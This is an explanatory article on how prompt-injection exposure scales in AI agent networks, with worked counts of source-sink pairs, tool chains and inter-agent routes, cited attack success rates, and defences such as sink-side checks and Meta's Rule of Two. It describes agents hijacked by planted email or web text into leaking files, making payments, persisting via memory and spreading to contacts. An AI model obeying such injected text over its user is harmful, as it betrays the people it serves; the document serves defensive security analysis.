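# How the attack surface of AI agent networks grows with tools, data sources and agents

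## How does text that an agent reads become a command?

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks for a person. Agents answer mail, search the web, write code and book travel. Developers now often link several agents, so that one agent's output becomes another's input. Much of the text that agents read comes from strangers, who can write instructions into an email or a web page hoping that an agent will follow them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The way a single agent handles text is the first factor in how quickly a network's exposure to prompt injection grows as developers add tools, data sources and agents.

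### The loop and the single context

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) settled on this definition in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM, or large language model, takes in text and produces more text. A tool is a function that the surrounding program can run for the model, such as one that fetches a web page or sends a message.

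At the start of a task, the program gives the model the user's request and a description of each tool. The model writes some reasoning and then a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and the values to run it with. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the text. The model then rereads everything and writes the next call, and this loop repeats until the task ends. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the loop into six steps, of which the search for background documents and the written-out reasoning are optional. The model only writes text and the program acts on it, so anyone who can influence what the model reads may be able to influence what the program does.

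*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes how a template builds the text an agent reads, called its context. The template joins the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the tool results into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Special tokens mark where each part begins, and nothing else in the architecture keeps the parts separate.

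Text from other sources joins the same sequence. With retrieval, the program searches a document collection and pastes matching passages into the context. An agent with memory stores notes in one session and reads them in a later one. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard created by the AI company Anthropic, lets developers connect agents to outside services through MCP servers, programs that each offer a set of tools. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification describes these tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and call them by itself. The tool descriptions are also text that someone wrote, and the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification classifies them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Messages from other agents also arrive as text.

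An office manager at a small building firm might use such an assistant to read incoming mail, web pages and a folder of shared files, and to send mail. The manager asks it to go through the overnight mail and answer whatever is routine. After it opens three messages, its context holds the developer's instructions, the manager's request, the tool descriptions and the words of three people the manager may never have met. The manager would give these texts very different authority, but they appear in the context as consecutive stretches of tokens.

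### Why no reliable marker separates instructions from data

SQL injection is a similar problem in older software, and developers have largely solved it. An attacker types database commands into a web form, and the database runs them. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so the database never interprets the input as a command. In December 2025, David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against expecting the same fix for language models in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He argued that a model doesn't handle instructions and data separately, because it only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. He suggested treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can trick into misusing its privileges.

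A model can mistake text it reads for a command even when there is no attacker. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) simulated an email client in which the model was instructed to summarise mail and never act on requests inside it. When a harmless message about a team-building event asked the recipient to confirm receipt, the model wrote the call that sends the confirmation.

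Zverev and colleagues also turned separation into something measurable. Take a task $s$, some data $d$ and a short unrelated request $x$. Run the model $g$ once with $x$ among the data and once with $x$ among the instructions, and compare the two sets of possible outputs with a measure of dissimilarity $D$, averaged over many cases:

$$\mathrm{sep}(g) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,d,x)}\big[\,D\big(g(s,\,x+d),\; g(s+x,\,d)\big)\big]$$

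A model scores zero if it reacts the same way to a request in its instructions as to one in its data. The practical test uses requests whose answers are easy to spot in the output. In one case, the model should classify the sentiment of a business report, and a sentence in the report asks for the word for a group of crows. If "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the question instead of only classifying the text. The practical score is the share of requests that a model leaves unanswered in the data, out of those it answers when they are in the instructions. On a set of 9,160 cases, no tested model reached high separation, and careful prompting and further training either helped little or made the models less useful. The models are from the generation of GPT-4 and Llama 3, which is old by now, and the test covers only single exchanges without tools.

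Developers train models to rank text by the tags around it, so that a user's words outrank a tool's output. But tone and phrasing can override the tags, and an attacker controls both. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained small classifiers on models' internal activity, using identical web text in different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. They then put text written the way a user writes inside tool tags. Across four models, the classifiers still gave it a 76 to 88% probability of being the user's. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a file, the success rate rose from 2% for the planted commands rated least likely to be the user's to 70% for those rated most likely. The four models are mid-sized and open, and the largest commercial ones may behave somewhat differently.

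*ASIDE* (2025) is an attempt to build the missing separation between instructions and data into the model's architecture. Even a perfect marker for data would leave a difficulty, because users often want an agent to act on what it reads. Wang and colleagues call these context-dependent tasks, where the agent has to follow a configuration file, for example, or choose between two actions depending on what it finds. The building firm's manager wants the assistant to answer the routine requests that customers send by mail. If it ignored every request in its data, it would avoid this problem but be of little use to her.

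### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct injection, the attacker is the user, who words a request to override the developer's instructions. An indirect injection ("injection" for short) comes from a third party who has no access to the system but leaves instructions where an agent will read them while working for someone else. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, February 2023) introduced the idea when most work still assumed that the attacker was the user.

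Greshake and colleagues built a test assistant much like the building firm's. It could search the web, open pages, read and send mail, look into an address book and keep notes. All the content was prepared, so the tests touched no real system. An injection could reach the assistant through an email or a page that a search returned. They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read the page open in the user's browser. Instructions on the page that a human visitor could not see still steered it, and material that its filters blocked in the chat window got through when it was inside a page.

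Memory allowed an injection to persist after a reset. The test assistant copied part of a planted instruction into its notes. After the researchers reset it, the assistant behaved normally until a user asked it to look up the last conversation. Reading the note started the planted behaviour again. In another test, the assistant sent the injection to people in the address book, an early case of self-replication.

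### From source to sink

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines *attack surface* as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. For agents, much of that boundary consists of text. An untrusted channel is any route by which text that an outsider can influence enters the context, and a source is the place where it enters. Sources include the firm's inbox, any web page the assistant opens, and the shared folder if subcontractors can put files there. A sink is an action that can do harm, such as sending data out. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) takes the terms "source" and "sink" from conventional security engineering and points out that an attacker needs both.

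Suppose an outsider who wants the firm's customer list sends an ordinary-looking enquiry containing instructions for the assistant. The program fetches the overnight mail and adds it to the context. The model reads the instructions together with the manager's broad request and, if the attack works, treats them as part of the job. It calls the file tool to find the list, and the program adds the result to the context. The model then writes a call to the mail tool, with the list in the body and the outsider's address in the recipient field, and the program sends the message. The manager had authorised the assistant to make all these calls, and she may notice nothing wrong when she gets her summary of the morning's mail.

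OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) uses nearly the same case, in which an agent answering the user's overnight email sends the user's bank statements to an attacker. OpenAI adds that broad instructions make this easier, since almost anything can pass for part of the task. EchoLeak, a real flaw described in lecture slides from UT Austin, allowed a single email to make Microsoft Copilot send out files. Outside researchers also reported an email attack on ChatGPT in 2025 that worked in half of the tests.

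An attack of this kind can be stopped at more than one point. According to OpenAI, most of the attacks it sees on ChatGPT fail because the safety-trained model refuses. If the model complies, a separate check looks for information from the conversation that is about to be sent to a third party, and either asks the user to confirm the transfer or blocks it. The refusal works at the source and depends on the model's judgement. Because the check works at the sink, it might still stop the customer list from being sent after the model had been fooled.

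### What an attack success rate measures

"Half of the tests" is an attack success rate, the share of test attempts in which the injection achieves the attacker's stated goal. Much of the research takes its rates from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment with four simulated settings: an office suite, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and an online bank. It gives agents 74 tools and 97 user tasks. Within each setting, it pairs every user task with every attacker goal, so the office suite's 40 tasks and 6 goals give 240 test cases, and the four settings together give 629.

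The injection stands where an outsider's text would naturally appear, for instance in the body of an email. After each run, ordinary code inspects the simulated setting to see whether the money moved or the message went out. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge, because the injection might hijack the judge too. They report three figures:

- benign utility, the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks;
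- utility under attack, the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects;
- targeted attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker gets what he wanted.

The attack success rate means little without the other two figures, because an agent that does nothing has a perfect rate of zero. In the 2024 tests, weak models often looked safer than strong ones. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest this is because a weak model often fails to complete the attacker's task even when it follows the injected instructions.

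The attack success rate also depends on the channel through which the text reaches the agent. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, ran 13 models in AgentDojo and placed the same text either in a tool's output or in the tool's description. Gemini 3 Flash obeyed it 8.8% of the time in the output and 74.6% in the description, while GPT-4.1 obeyed it 54.9% of the time in the output and 6.8% in the description. Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 swapped places in the safety ranking when the channel changed. For most models, testing only tool outputs missed little (the median shortfall was 1.4 percentage points), but that test alone could not show which models were the exceptions. Testing both channels helped, because the channel that was riskier for a model across three of AgentDojo's settings was also riskier in the fourth in 76.9% of cases.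 A single attack success rate therefore applies to a particular combination of model, channel and attack, and may be a poor guide to the risk from the next channel a firm adds.

### One more tool, one more agent

The building firm now connects its assistant to the bank through an MCP server so that the assistant can make payments. Every email, web page and shared file that could have led to an unintended message can now also lead to an unintended payment. The assistant also starts reading new text, including the server's descriptions of its tools and the reference lines that strangers write on incoming transfers.

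Some tools both read and act. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that fetching a web page can send data to an attacker who owns the site, because the address the agent requests can contain the data. The assistant's web reader was therefore a sink from the first day, although the manager presumably thought of it as a way to look things up.

Then the firm adds a second agent to do the bookkeeping. This agent reads no outside mail, but it gets its work from messages that the mail assistant writes after reading outside mail. An outsider now has a possible route to an agent he can't write to directly. The injected instruction may not survive the mail assistant's rewording. If it does, and the bookkeeping agent saves it with its notes in the shared folder, the mail assistant may read it again next week.

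The firm has bought one tool and one agent, but it isn't obvious how much they increase its exposure. If each new source only adds its own separate chance of failure, exposure should rise roughly in proportion to the number of sources. It could rise faster if it depends on the combinations of source, sink and route. If injections can copy themselves from agent to agent, a network might contain them only up to some level of connection between agents.

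## What can be counted as agents, tools and data sources are added?

The building firm's exposure looks linear if one counts sources (places where an outsider's text can enter) and combinatorial if one counts the ways to pair a source with a sink (an action that can do harm). Before the bank connection, its assistant had three sources (the inbox, web pages and the shared folder) and two sinks (sending mail and requesting web addresses), which made six pairs. The connection added two sources (tool descriptions and transfer references) and one sink (payments), bringing the totals to five sources and fifteen pairs.

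A network with $s$ sources has $s$ entry points. If it also has $k$ sinks, it has $s \times k$ source-sink pairs, so a new source adds $k$ pairs and a new sink adds $s$. Doubling both sources and sinks quadruples the number of pairs. If a firm adds only sources, the number of pairs grows in proportion to the number of sources.

### Adding up entry points

Software engineers used a linear count of this sort long before language models. *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) describes how Michael Howard of Microsoft measured the attack surface of Windows. He listed the features that attackers often used, weighted each by how likely an attack on it was, and added up the weights. He and two colleagues applied the method to seven versions of Windows, using twenty types of feature, and Windows Server 2003 had the smallest total. Experts chose the weights by intuition,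 and Manadhata and Wing found no systematic way to choose them when they tried the method on Linux.

They therefore built a formal model in which a program's attack surface is a triple $\langle M, C, I \rangle$. $M$ is the set of methods, or pieces of code, that receive or send data. $C$ is the set of channels through which outsiders connect, and $I$ is the set of stored items, such as files, that both outsiders and the program can reach. $M$ includes methods that receive outside data through another method. By the same logic, the firm's bookkeeping agent belongs to the attack surface, although it reads no outside mail itself.

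Manadhata and Wing prove that if system $A$ has all of system $B$'s resources in this triple and at least one more, $A$ is open to more potential attacks than $B$. Every sequence of actions possible against $B$ is also possible against $A$, and at least one new sequence uses the added resource. The theorem does not give a rate of growth. Because an attack in this model is a sequence of actions, one new resource may add many attacks, but the metric rises only by that resource's weight. The weight depends on the damage an attacker could do with the resource and the effort needed to gain access to it.

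Attacks also succeed more often through some of an agent's entry points than others, which a simple count doesn't show. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) listed 14 ways to attack a six-agent system that analyses financial documents, and tried each with 50 different texts. Across three older models, the highest success rate for each attack ranged from 16% for redefining the task through the user's input to 48% for planting instructions in a retrieved document.

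### Chains of tools

Stealing private data through an injection usually takes a tool that reads untrusted text, one that reads private data and one that sends data out. An agent with $a$, $b$ and $c$ tools of these kinds has $a \times b \times c$ possible chains that use one of each. With 4, 5 and 3 tools, there are 60 chains. Adding one more tool that reads untrusted text creates $5 \times 3 = 15$ more, for a total of 75. Doubling the original number of tools of each kind instead gives 480 chains, eight times the original count.

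The product is also zero if any of the three kinds of tool is missing. An agent with four tools for untrusted text, five for private data and none for sending has no complete chain, and adding one sending tool creates 20. A firm that removes the three sending tools from the twelve-tool agent breaks all 60 chains and keeps the other nine tools.

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examined 12,230 tools on public MCP servers and confirmed 487 that can bring in outside text, 406 that can read private data and 190 that can send data out. Taking one tool of each kind gives about 37.6 million possible chains, though no agent connects to every tool. An agent with 50 tools drawn at random from this collection would have 2.4 chains on average, and one with 100 tools would have about 20. Developers don't choose tools at random, but the calculation shows that the number of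 chains can grow with roughly the cube of the number of tools, even when more than nine in ten tools have none of these abilities.

The largest count for tools is the number of sets a developer could switch on. Each tool is either in or out, so $n$ tools make $2^n$ sets, and each new tool doubles the number. The twelve tools in the example make 4,096 sets, of which 3,255 contain at least one complete chain. Nobody has to test every set, because a set contains a chain exactly when it has at least one tool for each of the three jobs. The $2^n$ count matters only if some danger depends on a whole set and can't be found by testing any smaller part of it.

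Three tools can conflict even when every pair of them is compatible. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with network zones, the parts of a network where a tool may run. Suppose a mail tool may run in zones A and B, a file tool in B and C, and a search tool in A and C. Any two of them share a zone, but no zone allows all three, so checking only pairs would miss the conflict.

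In Schneider and colleagues' own catalogue of 32 tools, however, every forbidden triple contains a forbidden pair. They gave each tool one of 16 security policies and had a program reject combinations in which non-public data could reach a tool that sends data outside. It rejected 32.5% of the 992 ordered pairs of tools and 47.4% of the 4,960 triples. Twelve policies keep data inside the organisation, three send public data out, and the email policy conflicts with all the others. That makes $12 \times 3 + 15 = 51$ forbidden pairs of policies, which is the number the program rejected. It allowed 221 triples of policies, which is the number that can be formed from the twelve alone or the three alone, and these are the only triples without a forbidden pair. Triples therefore fail more often only because each contains three pairs. The percentages also depend on how the researchers distributed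 the policies among the tools, and they measure rule violations, not successful attacks.

Real applications use few of the possible tool combinations. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan et al., 2026) examined 20 popular open-source agent applications, averaging about 50 tools each. About 10 of the tools in each application were sinks, here meaning tools whose input can reach a risky operation such as running a command. Fifty tools with ten sinks allow about 24,000 chains of two or three tools that end in a sink. The study kept only chains in which one tool's output could feed the next and which an agent might plausibly run for a realistic task. That left 119 chains per application, or 12 per sink. The study confirmed 18 flaws per application. Most needed several tools, and outside material could trigger 38% of all the flaws without a malicious user. Requiring a realistic task may be too strict for injections,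 since a hijacked agent might run a chain that no such task would call for.

### Links and routes between agents

In a network of $n$ agents, each can send text to $n-1$ others, so there are at most $n(n-1)$ directed links, or 30 for six agents and 132 for twelve. The topology, which is the pattern of links developers build, may have far fewer. If one agent coordinates and the others exchange messages only with it, there are $2(n-1)$ links, or 10 for six agents and 22 for twelve.

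Shared storage can remove the benefit of having fewer links, even if nobody adds a new one. If all twelve agents can read and write to one folder, text can pass from any agent to any other, so the network in effect has all 132 links. The building firm's shared folder already connects its two agents this way.

A route is a sequence of links that leads from one agent to another, possibly through agents in between. To count the routes that visit no agent twice in a fully linked network, fix the two end agents and choose $j$ of the remaining $n-2$ as stops, in order. There are $(n-2)!/(n-2-j)!$ ways to do this, and $j$ can be anything from zero to $n-2$:

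$$R(n) = \sum_{j=0}^{n-2} \frac{(n-2)!}{(n-2-j)!}$$

This gives $1 + 4 + 12 + 24 + 24 = 65$ routes for six agents and 9,864,101 for twelve. The table shows how each count changes when the number of items doubles from six to twelve.

| Count | Formula | 6 items | 12 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry points | $n$ | 6 | 12 |
| Source–sink pairs, with half the items of each type | $s \times k$ | 9 | 36 |
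| Three-part chains, with a third of the tools for each job | $a \times b \times c$ | 8 | 64 |
| Directed links among agents | $n(n-1)$ | 30 | 132 |
| Sets of tools | $2^n$ | 64 | 4,096 |
| Routes without repeats between two given agents | $R(n)$ | 65 | 9,864,101 |

### From counts to probabilities

None of these numbers is a risk until it has a probability attached. Call it an exposure when an agent reads text that an outsider could have planted, and let $p$ be the chance that an attacker achieves his goal on that occasion. If $n$ exposures are independent, all of them fail with chance $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one success is

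$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

For $p = 0.02$ this gives 18% at $n = 10$ and 55% at $n = 40$. While $np$ is small, the result is close to $np$, so risk at first grows in proportion to the number of exposures. Each further exposure then adds less. The 11th adds 1.6 percentage points and the 41st only 0.9, because by then an earlier attack may well have succeeded.

$p$ has to include the chance that an attack is present at all. If one message in a thousand carries an injection and one injection in twenty works, $p$ is 0.00005. An assistant that reads 10,000 messages a year would still have a 39% chance of at least one successful injection in that year.

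The choice of $n$ matters just as much. In the earlier example, all 60 tool chains begin with one of the same four reading tools. If the attack succeeds or fails at the moment of reading, and the agent uses each of those tools once, there are four exposures, and at 2% each the risk is 8%. The chains determine what a hijacked agent can do, but they don't give the attacker extra chances to hijack it, so putting 60 exposures into the formula would overstate the risk as 70%.

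Without independence, $P$ can lie anywhere between two bounds:

$$p \;\le\; P \;\le\; \min(1,\, np)$$

The lower bound on $P$, the chance that at least one attack succeeds, is the chance of success on a single exposure. $P$ equals this bound when the attacks all succeed or fail together. The upper bound is the sum of the separate chances, $np$, which $P$ reaches when no two attacks ever succeed together, provided $np$ is at most one. For 40 exposures with a 2% chance each, $P$ lies between 2% and 80%.

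When an attacker repeatedly targets the same model, the chance of at least one success grows much more slowly than it would if the attempts were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred. For its successor, Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% within 200 on a graphical interface without added safeguards. Independent attempts would have reached that rate by the eighth. In a constrained coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts.

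A likely reason is that test cases differ in difficulty. If the chance of success $q$ varies from case to case with an average of $p$, the average risk after $n$ attempts is $\mathbb{E}[1-(1-q)^n]$, which can't exceed $1-(1-p)^n$. Attacks on easy cases succeed early, after which further attempts add nothing, and attacks on hard cases may never succeed. An outsider who sends the same assistant a hundred similar emails therefore probably gains less than the formula suggests. The same reduction may not apply to a hundred different channels, because a new channel may be an easy case.

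The expected number of successes equals $np$ whether or not the exposures are independent. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* (Dziemian, 2026) counts 464 participants and more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models in a large public competition, and none of the models was immune. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts for every model. Participants could choose their targets and adapt what had worked elsewhere, so the proportional rise reflects their continuing effort and doesn't show whether the attempts were independent.

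### Agents that fail together

Agents that run on the same model are likely to react similarly to the same text. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a single adversarial prompt could trigger all such agents at once. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) expects shared security weaknesses if a few similar models end up powering most agents.

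Such correlation makes it less likely that at least one agent fails, but more likely that all of them fail together. Suppose five agents read the same injection and each has a 2% chance of obeying it. If they react independently, the chance that at least one obeys is 9.6%, and the chance that all five obey is about three in a billion. If they always react alike, both chances are 2%. Correlation therefore helps a firm that any one failure would ruin, but badly hurts a firm that has its agents check each other's work. If that firm requires two agents to approve every payment, it might expect a failure rate of 0.04% and actually get 2%.

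Adding more agents doesn't remove the problem. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two agents' failures. The variance of the share of agents that fail is then

$$p(1-p)\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right]$$

As $n$ grows, the fraction shrinks towards zero but $\rho$ stays, so a large group still swings between hardly any failures and very many.

Using different models gives limited protection, because an injection that works on one often works on others. In the web-agent tests of *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average. Many injections that worked on weaker models failed on the strongest one, so those that worked on the strongest were roughly a subset of those that worked on the others. If this pattern held exactly, at least one agent in a mixed group would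 obey an injection as often as the weakest model does, and all of them would obey as often as the strongest does.

Evidence from ordinary errors supports the same conclusion, though less directly, because nobody was attacking the models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites findings that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, and warns that counting providers may overstate a system's diversity. Findings differ on whether a shared developer predicts the overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) lists shared developer, base architecture and size as correlates of similarity. In a study of agents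 in financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that a shared provider did not predict the harmful correlation, and that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak ones from the same company.

Different models' weaknesses do not overlap completely. In Sakib and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 had different weak channels, so a text that fooled an agent built on one might well fail on the other. A firm that wants its agents to check each other would have to measure how often they fail on the same injections, because counting its model suppliers is a poor substitute.

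### Why route counts overstate the risk

Two agents in a network of twelve are connected by 9,864,101 routes. These routes all draw on the same 132 links, and each one enters the target agent through one of only eleven. A defender could therefore block all the routes with a filter that reliably cleaned the text arriving on those eleven links.

An injection also has to survive each hop, meaning each passage from an agent to the next. Suppose every link passes it on with a chance $q$, independently of the others. A route with $j$ agents in between has $j+1$ links and works with chance $q^{j+1}$. Adding up the chances of all routes gives an upper bound on the chance that the injection reaches its target:

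$$P_{\text{reach}} \le \sum_{j=0}^{n-2} \frac{(n-2)!}{(n-2-j)!}\; q^{\,j+1}$$

For twelve agents and $q = 0.05$, the bound is 9.3%. The direct link contributes 5 percentage points and the ten routes with a single stop contribute 2.5. The other 9,864,090 routes together add 1.8.

At $q = 0.2$ the sum exceeds one, so it is no longer a useful bound, and the outcome depends on how many further agents each hijacked agent can infect. Independence is also doubtful when all the agents share a model, because an injection that fools one is more likely to fool the next. In the extreme case, an injection that succeeds at the first hop succeeds at every later one, and the chance of it travelling eleven hops is $q$ instead of $q^{11}$. Even then, at most twelve agents can be hijacked, however many routes lead to them.

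Network security had the same problem about twenty years ago with attack graphs. Jha, Sheyner and Wing, in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, describe an attack graph as a compact representation of all paths through a system that end with the intruder reaching his goal. Security teams drew these graphs by hand, which *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs* calls impractical beyond about a hundred nodes. Its automated method used model checking, which searches a system's possible states for violations of a rule.

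These graphs grew so large because each node recorded the state of the entire network, including everything the attacker had gained so far. A network of ten machines with five flaws each has 50 flaws, and if each flaw is either exploited or not, there are $2^{50}$ conceivable states, about a million billion. Many of these states can never occur, but *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation* (Ou, Boyer and McQueen, 2006) reports that the earlier tool still needed about 15 minutes for a network of this size and produced a graph with 10 million edges. Many paths differed only in the order of unrelated steps.

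Ou and colleagues made each node a single fact, such as "the attacker can run code on the file server", and drew edges from each fact to the conditions that make it possible. The rule that can add the most to the graph is that an attacker who controls machine $H_1$ can reach any machine $H_2$ that $H_1$ can reach over the network. With $N$ machines, there are at most about $N^2$ ways to fill in this rule, and the number of other conditions per rule is fixed, so the whole graph has size at most $O(N^2)$. They generated graphs for 1,000 fully linked machines on an ordinary desktop computer of the time, and the running time in this worst case grew somewhat faster than $N^2$ but slower than $N^3$. *Practical Attack Graph Generation for Network Defense* (2006) introduced another type of graph that grows almost linearly for typical networks.

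The number of separate paths through a compact graph can still be exponential. An earlier version of Ou and colleagues' software, which listed paths one by one, broke down on a real network of 20 machines. The compact graph doesn't list them, because a defender mostly needs to know whether the attacker can reach a machine and which conditions make that possible. This approach relies on the attacker keeping what he has gained, so the order of his steps rarely matters.

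The same approach suits networks of agents. One fact might be that the outsider's text can reach the bookkeeping agent's context, and a rule would extend that fact to each agent it links to. Twelve agents would need twelve such facts and at most 132 applications of the rule, one for each link. The attacker's gains are less secure here, since an agent may reword an injection or lose it when its context is cleared. The graph would therefore show where the text could go, but not how likely it is to arrive.

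Topology strongly affected the result in Ou and colleagues' tests. When they linked every machine only to a central one, the number of derived facts stayed constant as the network grew, because the only path to the target led through the centre. Agents that communicate only through a coordinator have the same topology, with one route between any two agents however many join. The coordinator then becomes the agent to protect. In Paul and Nandy's system, attacks on how the coordinator assigned tasks, combined results and ended the work succeeded in 24 to 32% of attempts.

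## What happens to one agent's exposure when it gets more tools and sources?

An agent that summarises web pages may read a prompt injection every day and still do little damage, as long as it has no private data and no way to send anything out. If a developer gives it access to the user's files and a mail tool, an injection in one of those pages could make it email the user's password to an attacker. Web browsing, file access and email each look harmless alone, so a developer who reviews tools one at a time will miss the danger of combining them.

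### Three abilities that are dangerous together

Willison (2025) named this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. An agent has the trifecta when it can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate externally in a way that could leak data. An outsider can then use text to instruct the agent what to look up and where to send it. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found such flaws between 2023 and 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the channel through which data could leave. When a user connects tools from several suppliers through MCP, no vendor can do the same because none controls the combination.

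Besides mail and web requests, data can leave through an image that the program loads or a link that the user clicks. Email alone can supply all three abilities, because an inbox holds private messages, strangers can write to it, and the agent can reply. The building firm's assistant therefore had the trifecta from its first day. So did agents that used the MCP server of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An attacker could file an issue, a public problem report, on a public project. An agent that read the issue could also open the user's private projects and publish what it found there in a pull request, a proposed change to the code.

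Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. Within a session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent needs human supervision or some other reliable check.

Meta's rule is broader than the trifecta because it includes "change state". An attacker who wants the building firm's money doesn't need to extract any data, because a payment to the wrong account is enough. Deleting files or changing someone's access rights would also count as changing state.

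Meta gives the example of an email assistant, which could satisfy the rule by reading mail only from trusted senders, by running without sensitive data, or by sending mail only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. The building firm couldn't use the first option, because new customers are strangers, and an assistant without the firm's records would be of little use to them. That leaves the restriction on sending, which takes some of the manager's time. An agent can also change which two properties it has during a session. It might browse the web without private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. That switch has to be one-way, because the text from the web is still in its context.

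Meta warns that a user may approve an action without reading it, and that the rule doesn't prevent lesser harms, such as false information in the agent's answer. A per-session limit can also miss an injection that the agent saves in its notes in one session and reads in the next, as happened with Greshake and colleagues' test assistant.

A single agent's exposure to data theft crosses a threshold when a new tool gives it the last ability an attacker needs. That tool makes every tool the agent already had more dangerous.

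### How soon an agent has all three

How many tools it takes to cross that threshold depends on how common the three abilities are. Zhao and colleagues collected 12,230 tools from 1,360 MCP servers on three public listings, choosing servers that users can run directly after download. A language model read the tool descriptions and flagged 5,666 tools as possibly risky. The researchers then had the coding assistant Cursor run the flagged tools, using fake secrets and marked outside text where they could. Three reviewers checked the logs and confirmed that 1,062 tools, or 8.7% of the total, were risky. The true share may be higher, because about 30% of the servers needed accounts that were hard to obtain, and others failed to run.

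The confirmed tools were spread thinly across servers:

| Abilities found on the server | Servers |
|---|---|
| Takes in outside text only | 121 |
| Reads private data only | 149 |
| Sends data out only | 89 |
| Takes in outside text and reads private data | 2 |
| Reads private data and sends data out | 3 |
| Takes in outside text and sends data out | 2 |
| All three | 2 |

These rows add up to 368 servers, but Zhao and colleagues give the total as 370. Their other tables don't explain the difference, which is too small to matter here.

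Only two servers have all three abilities in the trifecta, so checking servers one at a time would flag almost none of them for it. But choosing one server from each of the three single-ability groups gives $121 \times 149 \times 89$, or about 1.6 million, sets of three servers that together have all three abilities.

Suppose an agent connects to servers drawn at random from this collection. With one server, it has all three abilities about 0.15% of the time. The chance rises to about 4% with five servers, a little over 20% with ten, and about 60% with twenty. Going from five servers to ten makes a complete set roughly five times as likely, while going from ten to twenty makes it roughly three times as likely.

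Because people choose servers for different jobs, they probably collect all three abilities sooner than they would by choosing at random. The abilities cluster by purpose: 37% of the communication and email servers could send data out, 29% of the development and testing servers could read private data, and 28% of the social media servers brought in outside text. Zhao and colleagues also confirmed two tools that each have all three abilities. One of them runs any command on the user's computer, so it can fetch a web page, read a file and upload that file.

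### Whether a complete set can be exploited

Having the tools doesn't guarantee that an attack will work. Zhao and colleagues built ten chains from popular servers. Nine paired tools from different servers at random, and the other used a single Microsoft 365 server. They put an injection where the first tool would read it, gave Cursor an ordinary request, and checked whether the private data reached the attacker's account. In ten runs of each chain, nine chains worked at least once, and 36 of the 100 runs succeeded.

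The most successful chain joined a web page fetcher, a file reader and Gmail, and it worked in eight of its ten runs. The chain that never worked joined a web scraper, a work-planning tool and a tool that creates folders in a record collection. Zhao and colleagues think the model was unlikely to use such unrelated tools together. Ten runs per chain show only a rough pattern, but if it holds, ordinary users would be more at risk, because they tend to connect tools that work well together.

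Cursor ran these tools without asking anyone for approval. Zhao and colleagues cite usage figures in which about 20% of new users and over 40% of experienced users approve all actions automatically.

The model mattered at least as much as the tools. In a further test, the researchers kept the chain of page fetcher, file reader and Gmail but varied the model, the program around it and the style of injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each resisted all 75 attempts, while 53 of 75 succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 45 of 60 against DeepSeek R1. The test used only three fixed styles of injection, though, and the repeated strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 described earlier suggest that a persistent attacker would do better.

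### Each tool adds two channels

A new tool brings text into the agent's context through both its description and its output. The description comes from whoever runs the tool's server, while the output of a mail or web tool may contain text from any stranger. In a plain MCP setup, the program puts every tool's description into the context on every turn (Rai, 2026, *Beyond Plain MCP*), but the agent reads a tool's output only after calling it.

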